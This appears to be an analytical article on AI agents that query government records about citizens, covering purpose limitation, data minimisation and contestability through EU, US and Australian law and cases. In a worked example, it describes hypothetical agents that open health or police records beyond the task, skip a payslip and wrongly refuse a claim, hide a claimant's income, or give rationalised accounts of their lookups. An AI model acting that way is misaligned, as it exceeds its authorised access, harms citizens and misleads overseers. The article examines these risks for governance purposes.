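# AI agents that act on government records about citizens: purpose limitation, data minimisation and the right to challenge decisions

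## AI agents, citizen records and three duties

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a language model to pursue a goal over several steps, calling tools that can, for example, query a database, issue a payment instruction or send a letter. Since about 2025, several governments have been building or testing agents for public services, and some of these agents work with citizen records. Citizen records are information about identifiable people that a public body holds under legal authority, such as tax returns or benefit files. Three duties govern what the public body may do with them. Purpose limitation restricts what it may use the records for, and data minimisation restricts how much of them it may use. Contestability requires that people can find out about a decision and have it corrected if it is wrong. All three duties are older than AI agents, and they bind the public body whether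 a clerk, a fixed program or an agent does the work.

### How an agent handles a request

Suppose an employer cuts a parent's working hours. The parent reports the change to the welfare agency and asks for help with the rent. The agency needs to know where the family lives, what it now earns and what support it already gets. Each of these facts is held in a register, an official database that serves as the authoritative source for one kind of fact. The agency's AI agent may query the address, earnings and benefit registers through a data exchange layer, shared infrastructure that public bodies use to query each other's registers (Estonia's X-Road is the best-known example). The same connection also leads to health and police data, which the agent doesn't need for this request.

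Older kinds of government software would treat this request differently. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) sort the systems people call "AI" by what each allows officials and citizens to do. The simplest are hand-coded systems, in which programmers write every rule. One example is ACCESS, Florida's platform for deciding who is eligible for benefits. Such a system would fetch the three records specified in its code, apply a formula and return an amount. A mistake in a rule can still do great harm because the rule applies to everyone, but an auditor can read every query the system will ever make before it is launched.

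A risk score is based on past cases instead of written rules. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a fairly simple statistical formula that its developers fitted to old child welfare records. Experts can inspect that formula, but they cannot meaningfully inspect more complex models. *AI in Government* describes how tax administrations score taxpayers' behaviour to pick cases for review. For the parent, a high score might send the claim for a fraud check. The system only produces the score, and somebody else has to act on it.

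A chatbot produces text in reply to a question, and a government can keep it away from citizen records. GOV.UK Chat, which the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) officially launched in May 2026, draws its answers from published guidance. Its builders first removed the types of document likely to contain personal data, according to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*. The service also tells people not to share personal information and filters out any they do share (GDS, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). It could tell the parent which kinds of rent support exist, but not why a payment had stopped. In a comment on the launch announcement, one reader asked for help with an e-visa that would not link to an online immigration account. Published guidance can't resolve that kind of problem, because someone has to check the individual's record.

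An agent can open the file and then choose what to open next, because its language model picks each step after reading the result of the last. Suppose the earnings register still holds the parent's old full-time wage because the employer has not yet filed this month's figures. A data-matching program, which compares records from different sources to find discrepancies, would report a mismatch and stop. An agent might check earlier months, write to the parent or look for an explanation in other records. A health record could explain the shorter hours, and a police record could mention a second adult at the address. Each lookup makes some sense as a step towards the goal, but no programmer listed any of them in advance. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that checking outputs afterwards is no longer enough, and that agencies must monitor an agent while it runs and be able to intervene.

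An agent's mistakes can also cause harm before anyone sees them. New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, which did damage only if somebody believed it. An agent with permission to write to the benefit register could stop the parent's payment before anybody had read its output.

The meaning of "agentic AI" is not quite settled. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reserves the term for systems of several co-ordinated agents that work for long periods with little supervision, as *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* explains. Officials and suppliers often use it more loosely. For citizen records, the number of agents matters less than whether the system selects its own queries. Researchers have been imprecise too. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 influential papers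 on AI in government and found that 31% opened with one kind of system and then studied another, and 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support. Most evidence about "AI in government" concerns rules, scores and chatbots, and it applies to agents only where the mechanism is the same.

### Records that people cannot withhold

Identity systems hold names, birth dates, addresses and family ties, and sometimes fingerprints or iris scans, as India's Aadhaar does. Welfare files add rent, savings and the members of the household, and often medical evidence or an account of a separation. Tax systems hold wages, interest and property. In many countries, employers and banks report much of this directly to the tax authority, not through the person concerned.

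Consent protects people poorly when a government agency holds their records, because they often have little choice about dealing with it. People who distrust the tax office cannot switch to another one as they could with a shop, and most states penalise those who fail to file a return or register a birth. Claiming a benefit is formally voluntary, but a parent who cannot pay the rent has little choice. The protection therefore has to come from limits on the agency itself.

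Government records about citizens leak, and criminals want them. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) reports that Jim Clifford, an official at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), puts fraudsters' attempts to obtain unauthorised information at about one billion a month. Records also mislead the officials who rely on them. When an entitled person loses a benefit because of stale or mismatched data, this is called an exclusion error. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a crude use of income data produced unlawful debts on a national scale.

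### Behind the caseworker, in front of the public, or on the citizen's side

An agent can assist a caseworker, who alone deals with the parent and makes the decision. The IRS is piloting a tool of this sort. Its existing machine-learning models flag anomalies in tax returns, and staff then write to the taxpayer. Clifford wants the agent to read the taxpayer's reply, summarise it, build a case and pass it to an employee for a decision. He told Bracken that judgments would always stay with a human, and gave no date for deployment. This limits the agent's power, but less than it might seem, because the agent still selects what the employee sees. EconoTimes' *Google Starts Private Preview of AI Service for Select U.S. Agencies* (2026) reports that Google's government service, which Missouri and the US Department of Health and Human Services are testing, also leaves consequential decisions to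 staff.

The agency can instead open its agent to the public, so that the parent deals with it directly. The UK is moving in this direction. GDS (2025) sought suppliers for GOV.UK Companion, an agent inside the GOV.UK app that would first help people enter or re-enter work. Its procurement notice estimated that the contract would run from October 2025 to October 2026, with a possible extension to April 2027. Anthropic, whose Claude model powers the assistant, describes it as guiding people through government processes as well as answering their questions. GDS also expects to pass some GOV.UK Chat users on to departments' own agents, and *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) mentions experiments with the technology for doing so. Estonia is rebuilding its Bürokratt chatbot to query the state's data infrastructure, and in the longer term aims to co-ordinate different agencies' agents. Under this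 arrangement, an official may never see the parent's case unless it is referred to one.

Finally, the parent might use a private company's agent to approach the agency for them. At a conference in September 2026, Mark Sawade, chief information officer of the Australian Taxation Office, said he expects people eventually to tell a personal agent in mid-July to fill out their tax return. Information Age's *Can you do my tax?* (2026) reports that Jonathon Thorpe, deputy chief executive of Services Australia, which runs the country's welfare payments, named two unsolved problems at the same conference. One is identity, because the government cannot yet prove whom an agent acts for. The other is liability when a citizen sets up an agent with poor safeguards and something goes wrong. Identity comes first in practice, because without that proof an agency could release the parent's benefit file to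 an agent controlled by a stranger.

Thorpe thought agents inside the organisation were "in some ways ... a lot easier", and saw a role for them supporting staff rather than dealing directly with the public. Thorpe still listed open questions about these internal agents, including who is accountable for an agent and how to check work done at machine speed.

Advocates want to go much further. *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) foresees back-office agents that decide cases and escalate only the unusual ones, and agents that combine public and private data under "fine-grained consent control". The paper largely leaves out AI governance and safety, and its reliance on consent is hard to reconcile with records that people have to supply.

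### What governments run in late 2026

Nobody has published a count of the AI agents that governments use. The closest evidence is a survey in the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), which found that 35 of 36 member countries used AI in at least one area of government. Thirty-one used it in internal processes and 27 in public services. About 64% used generative AI, most often to help officials draft and search. These figures cover 2023 and 2024, leave out Germany and the United States, and do not separate agents from other systems. They therefore show how widely governments had adopted AI before agents arrived, but provide almost no information about agents.

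Tax offices adopted AI early. The OECD's *Tax administration then and now* (2025) reports that 9% of tax administrations used AI in 2016 and 69% in 2023, with another 24% planning to start, according to Regfollower, a tax news site. The OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) reports that the most common use is detecting fraud and evasion. Tax offices do this mostly with scores and anomaly detectors.

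The survey is more telling on controls:

| Control | OECD countries reporting it, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 14 |
| Audits after deployment | 11 |
| Citizen feedback or complaint channels for AI | 8 |
| Accountability framework for misuse or errors of generative AI | 7 |
| Privacy-enhancing technologies in AI infrastructure | 6 |

A "yes" in the survey means that the control exists somewhere in central government, so actual coverage is probably lower than the results suggest. Some countries have added rules since the survey. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has issued guidance to government bodies on using AI agents (summarised in Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*). In September 2026, the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government still judged in *Governing with agentic AI* that capabilities were developing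 faster than the arrangements for governing them.

The IRS, GDS and Services Australia describe only pilots, experiments and plans. None of them describes an agent that decides a tax or benefit case alone.

### The duties, and when they conflict

Purpose limitation bars an agency from using data collected for one stated purpose for an incompatible one without a legal basis. The parent's employer reported the wages for tax, so the welfare agency needs a legal ground to use them for housing support. It would need another to use them for, say, a search for undeclared partners. Officials often see the rule as an obstacle. Clifford complained of "legislative and regulatory constraints" on sharing data between agencies and hoped for a breakthrough, arguing that sharing would serve and protect taxpayers better. It might, but the same constraints stop agencies from using a tax return as a general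 file on the person who sent it.

Under data minimisation, an agency with a lawful purpose may collect, read, pass on or keep only the data that the purpose requires. A rent decision, for example, may need three months of earnings but not ten years. An agent can break this rule through over-collection, which is reading personal data that its task does not need, or over-disclosure, which is passing personal data to a tool, person or file with no need for it. Opening the parent's health record is over-collection even if the agent finds nothing useful and closes it again. An agent that copies the parent's full benefit history into a letter to the landlord commits over-disclosure.

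Contestability means a person's practical ability to learn of a decision, understand its grounds, challenge it and have it corrected. An appeal form is little use to a parent who does not know that their claim was refused because of an out-of-date wage record. Contestability depends greatly on who made the decision. An automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and is made by the agency without meaningful human involvement. Human review means that an official with the power to change the decision examines it, before or after it takes effect. When an official only clicks "approve" on an agent's summary, the decision does not clearly fit either definition.

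These duties can conflict. To challenge the refusal, the parent needs a record of what the agent read and did, but keeping that record means storing more personal data.

AI researchers generally use "alignment" to mean getting a system to do what its makers or users intend. A public agency needs a broader definition, because its agent must follow the agency's lawful instructions, comply with the law behind them and respect the citizen's legal entitlements. If a manager told the agent to close any claim with an unexplained mismatch after seven days, but the statute gave claimants a month to reply, an agent that obeyed would be misaligned. An agent that hid a claimant's second income to help them would also be misaligned.

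Cases are harder when every party means well. Suppose the parent qualifies for a higher payment because their child is disabled, but has not mentioned the disability. The agent could learn this from the health record and get the family more money, but it would be using medical data for a purpose the family was never told about. Asking the parent instead would be slower and would fail if the parent never answered. Whether the agent may read the record without asking depends on what the law allows one public body to do with records that another collected.

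## Legal analysis of reusing citizen records

In the European Union, whether the agent may open the parent's health record depends mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 5 requires the purposes to be specified, explicit and legitimate (purpose limitation) and the data to be adequate and relevant to them (data minimisation). The public body must also be able to show that it complies.

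Article 6 adds that every use needs a legal basis. A welfare agency will usually rely on a legal obligation or a public-interest task assigned by law. Mikiver and Siitam (2024), in *Data-driven Public Administration and the GDPR*, explain that national or EU law must lay down this basis. Legislators do not need to pass a separate act for every operation, but the basis must be clear and precise, and people must be able to foresee how officials will apply it.

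### Testing each lookup

If a housing statute makes rent support depend on household income, the welfare agency needs the parent's current wage to carry out its task. This need does not settle whether the agency may take the wage from the tax register, because the employer reported it for tax purposes.

The agency could argue that rent support is compatible with the original purpose. Article 6(4) lists what it must consider: the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for the person and any safeguards. For the wage record, the link is fairly loose. The employer had to report the figure, so the parent had no say. Pay is not among the GDPR's specially protected categories, but a family that loses rent support could lose its home. The agency would have a weak case if it relied on compatibility alone.

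Governments therefore usually legislate. Under Article 6(4), a law can authorise reuse even for an incompatible purpose if the law is a necessary and proportionate measure for one of the aims listed in Article 23, which include taxation and social security. Legal scholars disagree about which paragraph of Article 6 gives member states this power. Mikiver and Siitam favour reading the paragraphs together, so that a state may regulate reuse for public tasks but must meet the proportionality conditions. On any of these readings, permission to reuse data comes from the legislature or from the agency's own prior assessment, not from the agent's judgement that the data is useful.

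Use of the health record must satisfy Article 9 as well as Article 6. Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless a specific exception applies. Social security law can provide an exception, but a statute on rent support that never mentions medical records probably doesn't. Article 10 separately restricts the use of criminal conviction records.

Minimisation still applies once the agency has authority to reuse a record, and it can limit the detail of the data shared as well as the period they cover. Webber, in *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, asks whether a procurement agent needs entire litigation files or only a supplier's risk score. Similarly, if rent support is a fixed sum for anyone below an income ceiling, the tax register could show whether a person's income is below the ceiling without disclosing the wage. If the payment varies with income, the agent needs the figure.

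### What European courts have decided

In *Bara and Others* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a transfer much like the parent's. Romania's tax authority sent the declared incomes of self-employed people to the national health insurance fund, which then demanded arrears of contributions. Neither body had told the people concerned. The government relied on a statute that required public bodies to pass on the data needed to certify that someone was insured. But income was not needed for that, because people without taxable income could be insured too. The two agencies had set out the details of the transfer only in a protocol that they had not officially published.

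The judges held that EU law bars such transfers when the people concerned have not been informed, stressing that people need this information to use their rights to see and correct their data. The Romanian court had asked the broader question of whether authorities may process data not intended for them when this causes a retroactive financial loss. The judges treated that as a question about notice, so *Bara* is not a general ban on reuse. The ruling also interpreted the directive that preceded the GDPR, and the GDPR still has an exception to individual notice where a law expressly provides for the disclosure and protects people's interests. Even so, an agreement connecting the welfare agency's agent to the earnings register would have the same weakness as the Romanian protocol if no statute mentioned earnings and nobody told the parent.

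A Latvian case, C-175/20, concerned how much information an authority may request. On 28 August 2018, Latvia's tax authority told a car advertising website to restore the authority's access to vehicle identification numbers. It also demanded information on every passenger car advertised since 14 July, according to Horten's *EU judgment Tax authorities must comply with GDPR in connection with controls*. The website had six days to comply. The authority was looking for possible tax evaders among the sellers and had no particular suspect.

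The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the GDPR does not in principle prevent tax authorities from demanding personal data from companies. According to eucrim's *CJEU Rules on Scope of GDPR for Tax Authority Requests*, the data must be necessary for the specific purpose, and the demand must not cover a longer period than strictly necessary. The tax authority must prove both. Eubelius' *Information requested by the tax authorities* (2022) adds that companies risk breaching their own duties if they hand over data without checking the request.

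Mikiver and Siitam regret that the judges did not say how detailed the underlying law must be. In their reading, a general statute may suffice if the authority gives adequate reasons for each request. Having to justify a query in writing gives an official some incentive not to make it, but this requirement could be a poor safeguard against an AI agent because a language model can produce a plausible justification for any query in seconds.

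The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) addressed what an authority may do with bulk data once it has it, which the Latvian ruling did not cover. SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") was a Dutch instrument for finding fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax administration and other bodies could pool 17 categories of data, including debts, education, pensions and housing. A processor replaced names with codes and ran the linked files against a secret risk model. It then decoded the records of anyone flagged and passed them to government analysts, who chose whom to report as worth investigating. The law did not require anyone to notify these people individually.

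The Dutch government pointed to its closed list of data categories, the coding of names, the limits on retention and the scale of fraud, which it put at over half a billion euros. The judges accepted that fighting fraud justified some interference with privacy and found the statement of purpose specific enough. But they objected to using so much data for that purpose, since it was "hard to imagine" any personal data that the list excluded. Each participating body checked only whether its own files were necessary, and no independent party assessed the linked data as a whole beforehand. Because the risk model was secret, outsiders could not verify the bodies' checks either.

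The court based its decision on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It used the GDPR's principles as a guide but did not decide the specific GDPR claims. It also left in force the separate provision that let the bodies exchange data, so the judgment does not outlaw data matching. It is a first-instance ruling and does not bind courts elsewhere.

Its reasoning still fits the parent's case closely. The keepers of the address, earnings and benefit registers might each correctly conclude that the agent's query to them is necessary, but none of them would have assessed what the agent can learn from all three together. With SyRI, an independent reviewer could at least have examined a fixed set of files before they were linked. When an agent chooses its queries one at a time, a reviewer has no such set to examine unless the agency defines one.

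### Routine uses and tax secrecy in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 5. The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from disclosing a person's record without written consent unless an exception applies. One exception covers "routine uses", which must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency must publish its routine uses in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The exception resembles the European compatibility test, but the agency writes the list itself, and a broadly worded notice can cover many later disclosures. Another exception lets an agency's own employees see records they need for their duties.

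Both limits came under pressure in 2025. In March, the president ordered agency heads to remove "information silos" and give designated federal officials full access to unclassified records, with the stated aim of finding waste and fraud. Pell's *Privacy under siege* examines what the reported efforts to consolidate government data mean for the Privacy Act. Unions and others sued when the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, sought access to Social Security records. The government argued that the team needed the records to modernise systems and detect fraud. In June, the Supreme Court let the team have access while the case continued. This interim order did not finally decide what the Privacy Act allows.

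Tax records have stronger protection. Section 6103 of the tax code, which Congress enacted after the Watergate scandal, makes returns confidential unless a listed exception applies. One exception lets the IRS share information with other agencies for criminal investigations unrelated to tax, if the request identifies the taxpayer by name and address. In 2025 the IRS agreed to share data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) under this exception. ICE asked for the addresses of nearly 1.3 million taxpayers, and the IRS returned more than 47,000 matches, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*.

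The IRS later admitted that it had supplied addresses in response to incomplete requests. A district court remarked that ICE could have entered "00000" as an address and still received a real one (Thomson Reuters, *Members of Congress tell court IRS unlawfully gave ICE bulk addresses*).

The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* describes legal challenges to both the agreement between the agencies and the IRS's procedure for carrying it out. In February 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to block the agreement. The IRS had argued that it would follow section 6103 strictly, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* (2026).

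On 8 September 2026 the same appeals court upheld an injunction against the procedure, objecting that the IRS had automated the review of millions of records without individual checks. The government had argued that the injunction was unusual and would hinder law enforcement. The judges replied that it had no legitimate interest in investigations that violate the statute, and that complaints about the statute's limits should go to Congress. They also found that the challengers had standing to sue, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. The injunction is preliminary, though the judges left little doubt that they objected to the procedure. The government is also defending the policy in Boston, where it argued in an August 2026 brief that the law authorises the disclosures and that the challengers lack standing, according to Shaw's *Gov urges 1st Circuit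 to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*.

The contrast between the two rulings matters for AI agents because an agency that gives its agent a lawful instruction has not shown that the agent will carry it out lawfully. The IRS had an agreement that promised compliance, but its process skipped a check that a few lines of ordinary code could have made.

### What it means for a lookup to serve a purpose

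The legal tests depend on someone being able to say what a given use of data is for. Two theories offer ways to identify that purpose, but both are harder to apply when an agent chooses its own steps.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the theory of contextual integrity in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and a later book. It describes a flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and the condition on which it passes, such as confidentiality or legal compulsion. The flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its social setting. A doctor who sends a patient's test results to a specialist in confidence follows the norms of medicine. Passing the same results to a welfare agency breaks those norms, because both the recipient and the condition have changed. Nissenbaum allows that a new flow may be justified if it serves the setting's aims and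 values better than the old practice did, but whoever wants the change must show that it does.

For the health record, the theory sensibly implies that the agent should ask the parent, who may choose to send a doctor's letter. The theory is harder to apply to what happens inside the agent, which may advise the parent, process the claim and look for signs of fraud in a single run. A human agency would often give these jobs to different people, with different norms about what each may know. The agent can carry a medical detail from one role to the next without sending it to anybody, so an auditor who watched only transfers between agencies would miss it. An agent can also infer a new fact, such as that a partner has moved in, from records that were each transferred appropriately.

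Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, propose that an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose. An action can therefore be for a purpose even if it fails, as when a doctor consults a specialist who cannot make a diagnosis. The paper represents planning with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which each action leads to new situations with certain probabilities. Each outcome has a score for how well it satisfies the purpose, and the best plans are those with the highest expected score, excluding any with actions that add nothing. An auditor can then compare a log with the best plans. If none of them could have produced the logged actions, the organisation was not acting only for the stated purpose.

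This test would catch an agent that opened a police record with no possible bearing on the rent. The health record is a harder case. Suppose a correct decision scores 1 and loses 1% of its value for each day of delay. Writing to the parent takes 14 days and resolves the discrepancy 90% of the time, so its expected score is 0.9 × 0.99¹⁴, or about 0.78. Suppose also that the health record would explain the discrepancy at once in 20% of cases. Checking it first, and writing only if it doesn't help, has an expected score of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.78, or about 0.83. The best plan therefore includes reading the health record.

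The agent in this example has a genuine purpose and still over-collects. It would leave the record unread only if someone added a penalty of more than about 0.04 for reading it to the objective. The problem is quite general, because in standard decision theory, information that carries no penalty never lowers the expected value of a decision. Without a penalty for lookups, an agent's plan can include almost any record that might be relevant. The planning account can therefore expose some abuses of purpose, but it cannot replace data minimisation.

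The audit is also difficult to apply to language-model agents in practice, because it requires an explicit score and a model of what each action is likely to do. An agency that tells its agent in plain English to "resolve the claim" has supplied neither, and the agent may revise its plan after every result. If an auditor asks the agent why it opened a file, its answer might be a rationalisation.

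### The Spanish guidance

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), treats using an agent as a means of processing data, never as a purpose in itself. It advises organisations to imagine a person doing the same work. If an office assistant who books travel would use the same data and contact the same services, replacing the assistant with an agent requires no new legal basis.

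The AEPD also recognises that this comparison can fail. Agents can change the context and scope of processing and add new purposes, so an organisation that introduces one must review its compliance again. Any additional processing needs its own legal basis and, for health data and other special categories, an exception to the prohibition on processing such data. The organisation must inform people before the agent reuses their data for a new purpose.

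In the parent's case, an agent that makes the same three queries as a caseworker raises few new questions of legal basis, but one that also queries the health register does raise new questions. Because notice has to come first, an agent that finds halfway through a claim that a medical record might help can open it only if the agency has already decided that such lookups are lawful and told people about them. Otherwise, the agent has to stop and ask.

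The AEPD illustrates data minimisation with the task of checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. An agent could download the whole list, which exposes every other guest, or ask the organiser about that one person. The AEPD says the outcome depends on how the organisation designs the process and what instructions it gives, whether a human or an agent carries them out. It also says that if an agent handling complaints stores past cases to improve later answers, the organisation has to consider whether those memories need to contain any personal data. If a welfare agent used a stored record of one family's separation while handling another family's claim, it would be reusing a citizen record even though it had not queried a register.

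Under this approach, the agency defines the purpose for using records when it designs the system, instead of leaving the agent to infer it. That seems the right way to assign responsibility, since a court can hold the agency to account. However, the agency must then predict which records its agent will need, and much of the appeal of agents is that nobody has to predict this in advance.

### Asking once, and finding unclaimed benefits

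Strict limits on reuse also burden the parent. If the welfare agency cannot see the wage record, the parent has to find payslips and upload information that the state already holds. "Ask once" services avoid this by letting agencies share what a person has already supplied. An agent could also search for benefits that people have never claimed, such as the disability supplement in the parent's case. People who don't know that a benefit exists will not ask for it, so a rule that requires a request first fails the people who would gain most.

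Mikiver and Siitam have some sympathy for wider reuse because they regard efficient use of the state's data as a public interest, and they cite Estonia's success in cutting red tape. But they would allow mass screening only to protect important interests, and only under a statute that sets detailed limits. In their example, fire safety might justify comparing aerial photographs to find fences built too close to a neighbouring building, but a search for untidy lawns would not be justified. They consider the general data provision in Estonia's administrative procedure law too vague to authorise such screening.

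The main difficulty with benign reuse is that the same connection can work against people. An agent that reads the health register to find unpaid supplements can also find claimants whose condition has improved. Under ask-once arrangements, an outdated wage record that one agency corrects by hand could mislead several agencies at once. People may also tell the state less, which The Hague District Court thought plausible where privacy protection is weak. Tax systems depend heavily on honest reporting.

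A legislature can address part of this with a statute that names the medical fields the agent may check, allows the result to trigger an offer of the supplement, and forbids using it to refuse or reduce any payment. The parent could then ignore the offer at no risk. The intrusion would remain, because the agent would still have to screen the health records of many people who are owed nothing. Whether finding the people who are owed the supplement is worth this intrusion probably depends on how many there are and how much money they are missing.

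## Legal analysis of challenging an automated decision

An agent that uses only the records it may lawfully access can still get the parent's case wrong. Suppose it takes the old full-time wage from the earnings register, finds the family's income above the ceiling for rent support and refuses the claim. The parent had uploaded a payslip showing the lower wage, but the agent never opened it. To get the money, the parent has to find out what happened, prove the mistake and reach someone who can fix it.

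### The steps of a challenge

Together, US due-process law and EU data protection law set out six steps for challenging an automated decision. For each step, the agent has to produce information while it handles the case, because staff may be unable to reconstruct it months later.

| Step | What the parent needs | What the agent must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | To know that the agency has refused the claim | A dated letter giving the result, the agent's part in it and the deadline for a challenge |
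| Reasons | To see which fact and which rule led to the refusal | The wage figure, the income ceiling and the calculation |
| Evidence | To check the records behind the decision | A list of every record it read, with source and date, and every document it received but did not read |
| Hearing | To answer before losing money, where the stakes require it | A proposed decision, with existing payments continuing until the parent has had time to reply |
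| Review | To reach an official who can change the result | The full file, not only the agent's own summary |
| Correction | To stop the old wage causing further refusals | A list of every system and person that received the figure or a conclusion drawn from it |

The evidence list has to include the payslip that the agent did not open. A log of the agent's tool calls would record only the documents it opened, so a reviewer using it would see a single wage figure and no sign of the payslip. Access to evidence matters even more when an agency makes people disprove its figures, as Australia's did in the Robodebt scheme.

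Agents probably make correction harder than any other step. Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects someone's data to tell everyone it passed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. *Data protection and privacy risks*, by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes how an agent can spread a false statement through databases, other agents and later stages of a decision. An error in an agent's memory can also affect many decisions. Staff might correct the parent's wage in the register but leave a stored note that the household earns too much, and the agent would find that note when the parent next applied.

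### Hearings before a payment stops

The hearing step comes from Goldberg v. Kelly, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1970. New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice before ending their payments and let them object in writing, but offered a full hearing only after the payments had stopped. The Court held that due process required a hearing first, because someone who wrongly loses welfare may have nothing to live on while waiting for an appeal. Many recipients could not write well enough to make their case on paper, so they had to be allowed to appear in person. They also had to be able to question adverse witnesses. The decision-maker had to be impartial, rely only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and state reasons.

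In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the US Supreme Court declined to require a hearing before disability benefits were ended. Eligibility for these benefits did not depend on financial need and was decided largely from medical reports. The court weighed what the person stood to lose against the cost of extra procedure, taking into account how likely a mistake was and how far the procedure would reduce that risk. AI agents can assemble the evidence and draft a notice in minutes, so an agency has less excuse for skipping these steps on grounds of cost.

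Rent support is much closer to Goldberg than to Mathews, because the family could lose its home. But Goldberg protected people who were already receiving a benefit, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether first-time applicants have the same right to a hearing. So the parent would have a stronger claim if the agent stopped an existing payment than if it refused a new one.

The legal scholar Danielle Citron applied this tradition to software in *Technological Due Process* (2008). One of Citron's main examples was Colorado's benefits system, whose programmers had coded more than 900 incorrect versions of the eligibility rules. Citron argued that programmers were in effect making policy without the public consultation that new rules normally require. Citron's proposed remedies included testing the software, publishing its code, training hearing officers to distrust computer output, and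 keeping audit trails of the facts and rules behind each decision.

Publishing the code would help less with an agent. An auditor could find Colorado's errors by comparing the program with the statute, but an agent may interpret the statute anew in each case, so there may be no written rule to compare. Audit trails are much better suited to agents than published code is.

### When a score counts as a decision

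Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) treats this as a prohibition, so an agency can break it even if nobody complains. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises.

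A welfare agency would normally need a law authorising it to make automated decisions. The judges held that this law must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. It must also require measures to reduce errors and correct inaccuracies. Separate restrictions apply if the decision is based on health data.

The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. A lender refused a woman credit after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

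The CJEU ruled that calculating the score was an automated decision, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led a bank to refuse the loan. The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. According to a 2023 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, nobody disputed that the scoring was automatic or that refusing credit was the type of decision Article 22 covers; the difficult point was whether a score could be a decision.

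On this reasoning, an agency cannot avoid Article 22 just by having a caseworker sign what the agent recommends. If the caseworker almost always follows the recommendation, the recommendation may itself count as the decision. The argument is not conclusive, because *SCHUFA* involved two separate organisations. A welfare agency that runs its own agent holds all the information and can be made to explain the result, so the gap in legal protection that concerned the court is smaller.

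A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous. If caseworkers accept 97% of an agent's proposed refusals, and 97% of the proposals are correct, the caseworkers could be reviewing them carefully or carelessly. To find out which, the agency would have to check what they do with the incorrect 3%.

### An agent's smaller choices

An agent makes many choices before it recommends anything, and *SCHUFA* suggests that whether each one counts as a decision depends on its effect on the person. Closing the parent's file is a decision under this test, even if the agency's software records it as "no further action", because the family gets no money. Referring the claim for a fraud check is probably a decision if payments stop during the check, and probably not if they continue.

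Skipping the payslip is harder to classify. It has no legal effect by itself, and it does no harm if a caseworker later opens the document. But if the caseworker sees only a summary based on the register, the omission determines the outcome. A workable test is whether a different choice could have changed what the person received, and whether an official independently examined the point before the decision took effect.

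It seems better to attach the agent's choices about which records to use to the final decision, so that the parent learns from the refusal letter that the agent used the register's wage and did not read the payslip. If every lookup were treated as a decision, the parent could receive dozens of notices about one claim and would have trouble finding the one that mattered. Attaching the choices to the final decision would still miss some omissions. If an agent never considers the disability supplement, it issues no refusal, so the parent has nothing to appeal against.

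### Whether a computer's letter is a decision

In the Australian case Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), the tax office sent a taxpayer a letter offering a payout figure of about A$839,000, which appeared to include the interest on the debt. Pintarich paid it. The tax office then said it had never decided to waive the remaining interest and had sent the letter by mistake. An official had entered details into a template system, which generated the letter.

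Two of the three Federal Court judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it, and that no official had reached the conclusion in the letter. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to change as automated systems took over work that used to require human thought. The High Court declined to hear an appeal.

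The majority's test in *Pintarich* works badly for agents. If an agent refuses the parent's claim and no official considers it, the parent may receive a letter and lose income without there being a decision for a court to review. The test would also let an agency disown an agent's promise after someone had relied on it, which is roughly what happened to Pintarich. Legislatures can prevent this by treating an agent's decision as that of the department's head, as Australia's social security law already does for a computer program's decision. The test therefore matters most where the statute has no such provision.

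### What an explanation must contain

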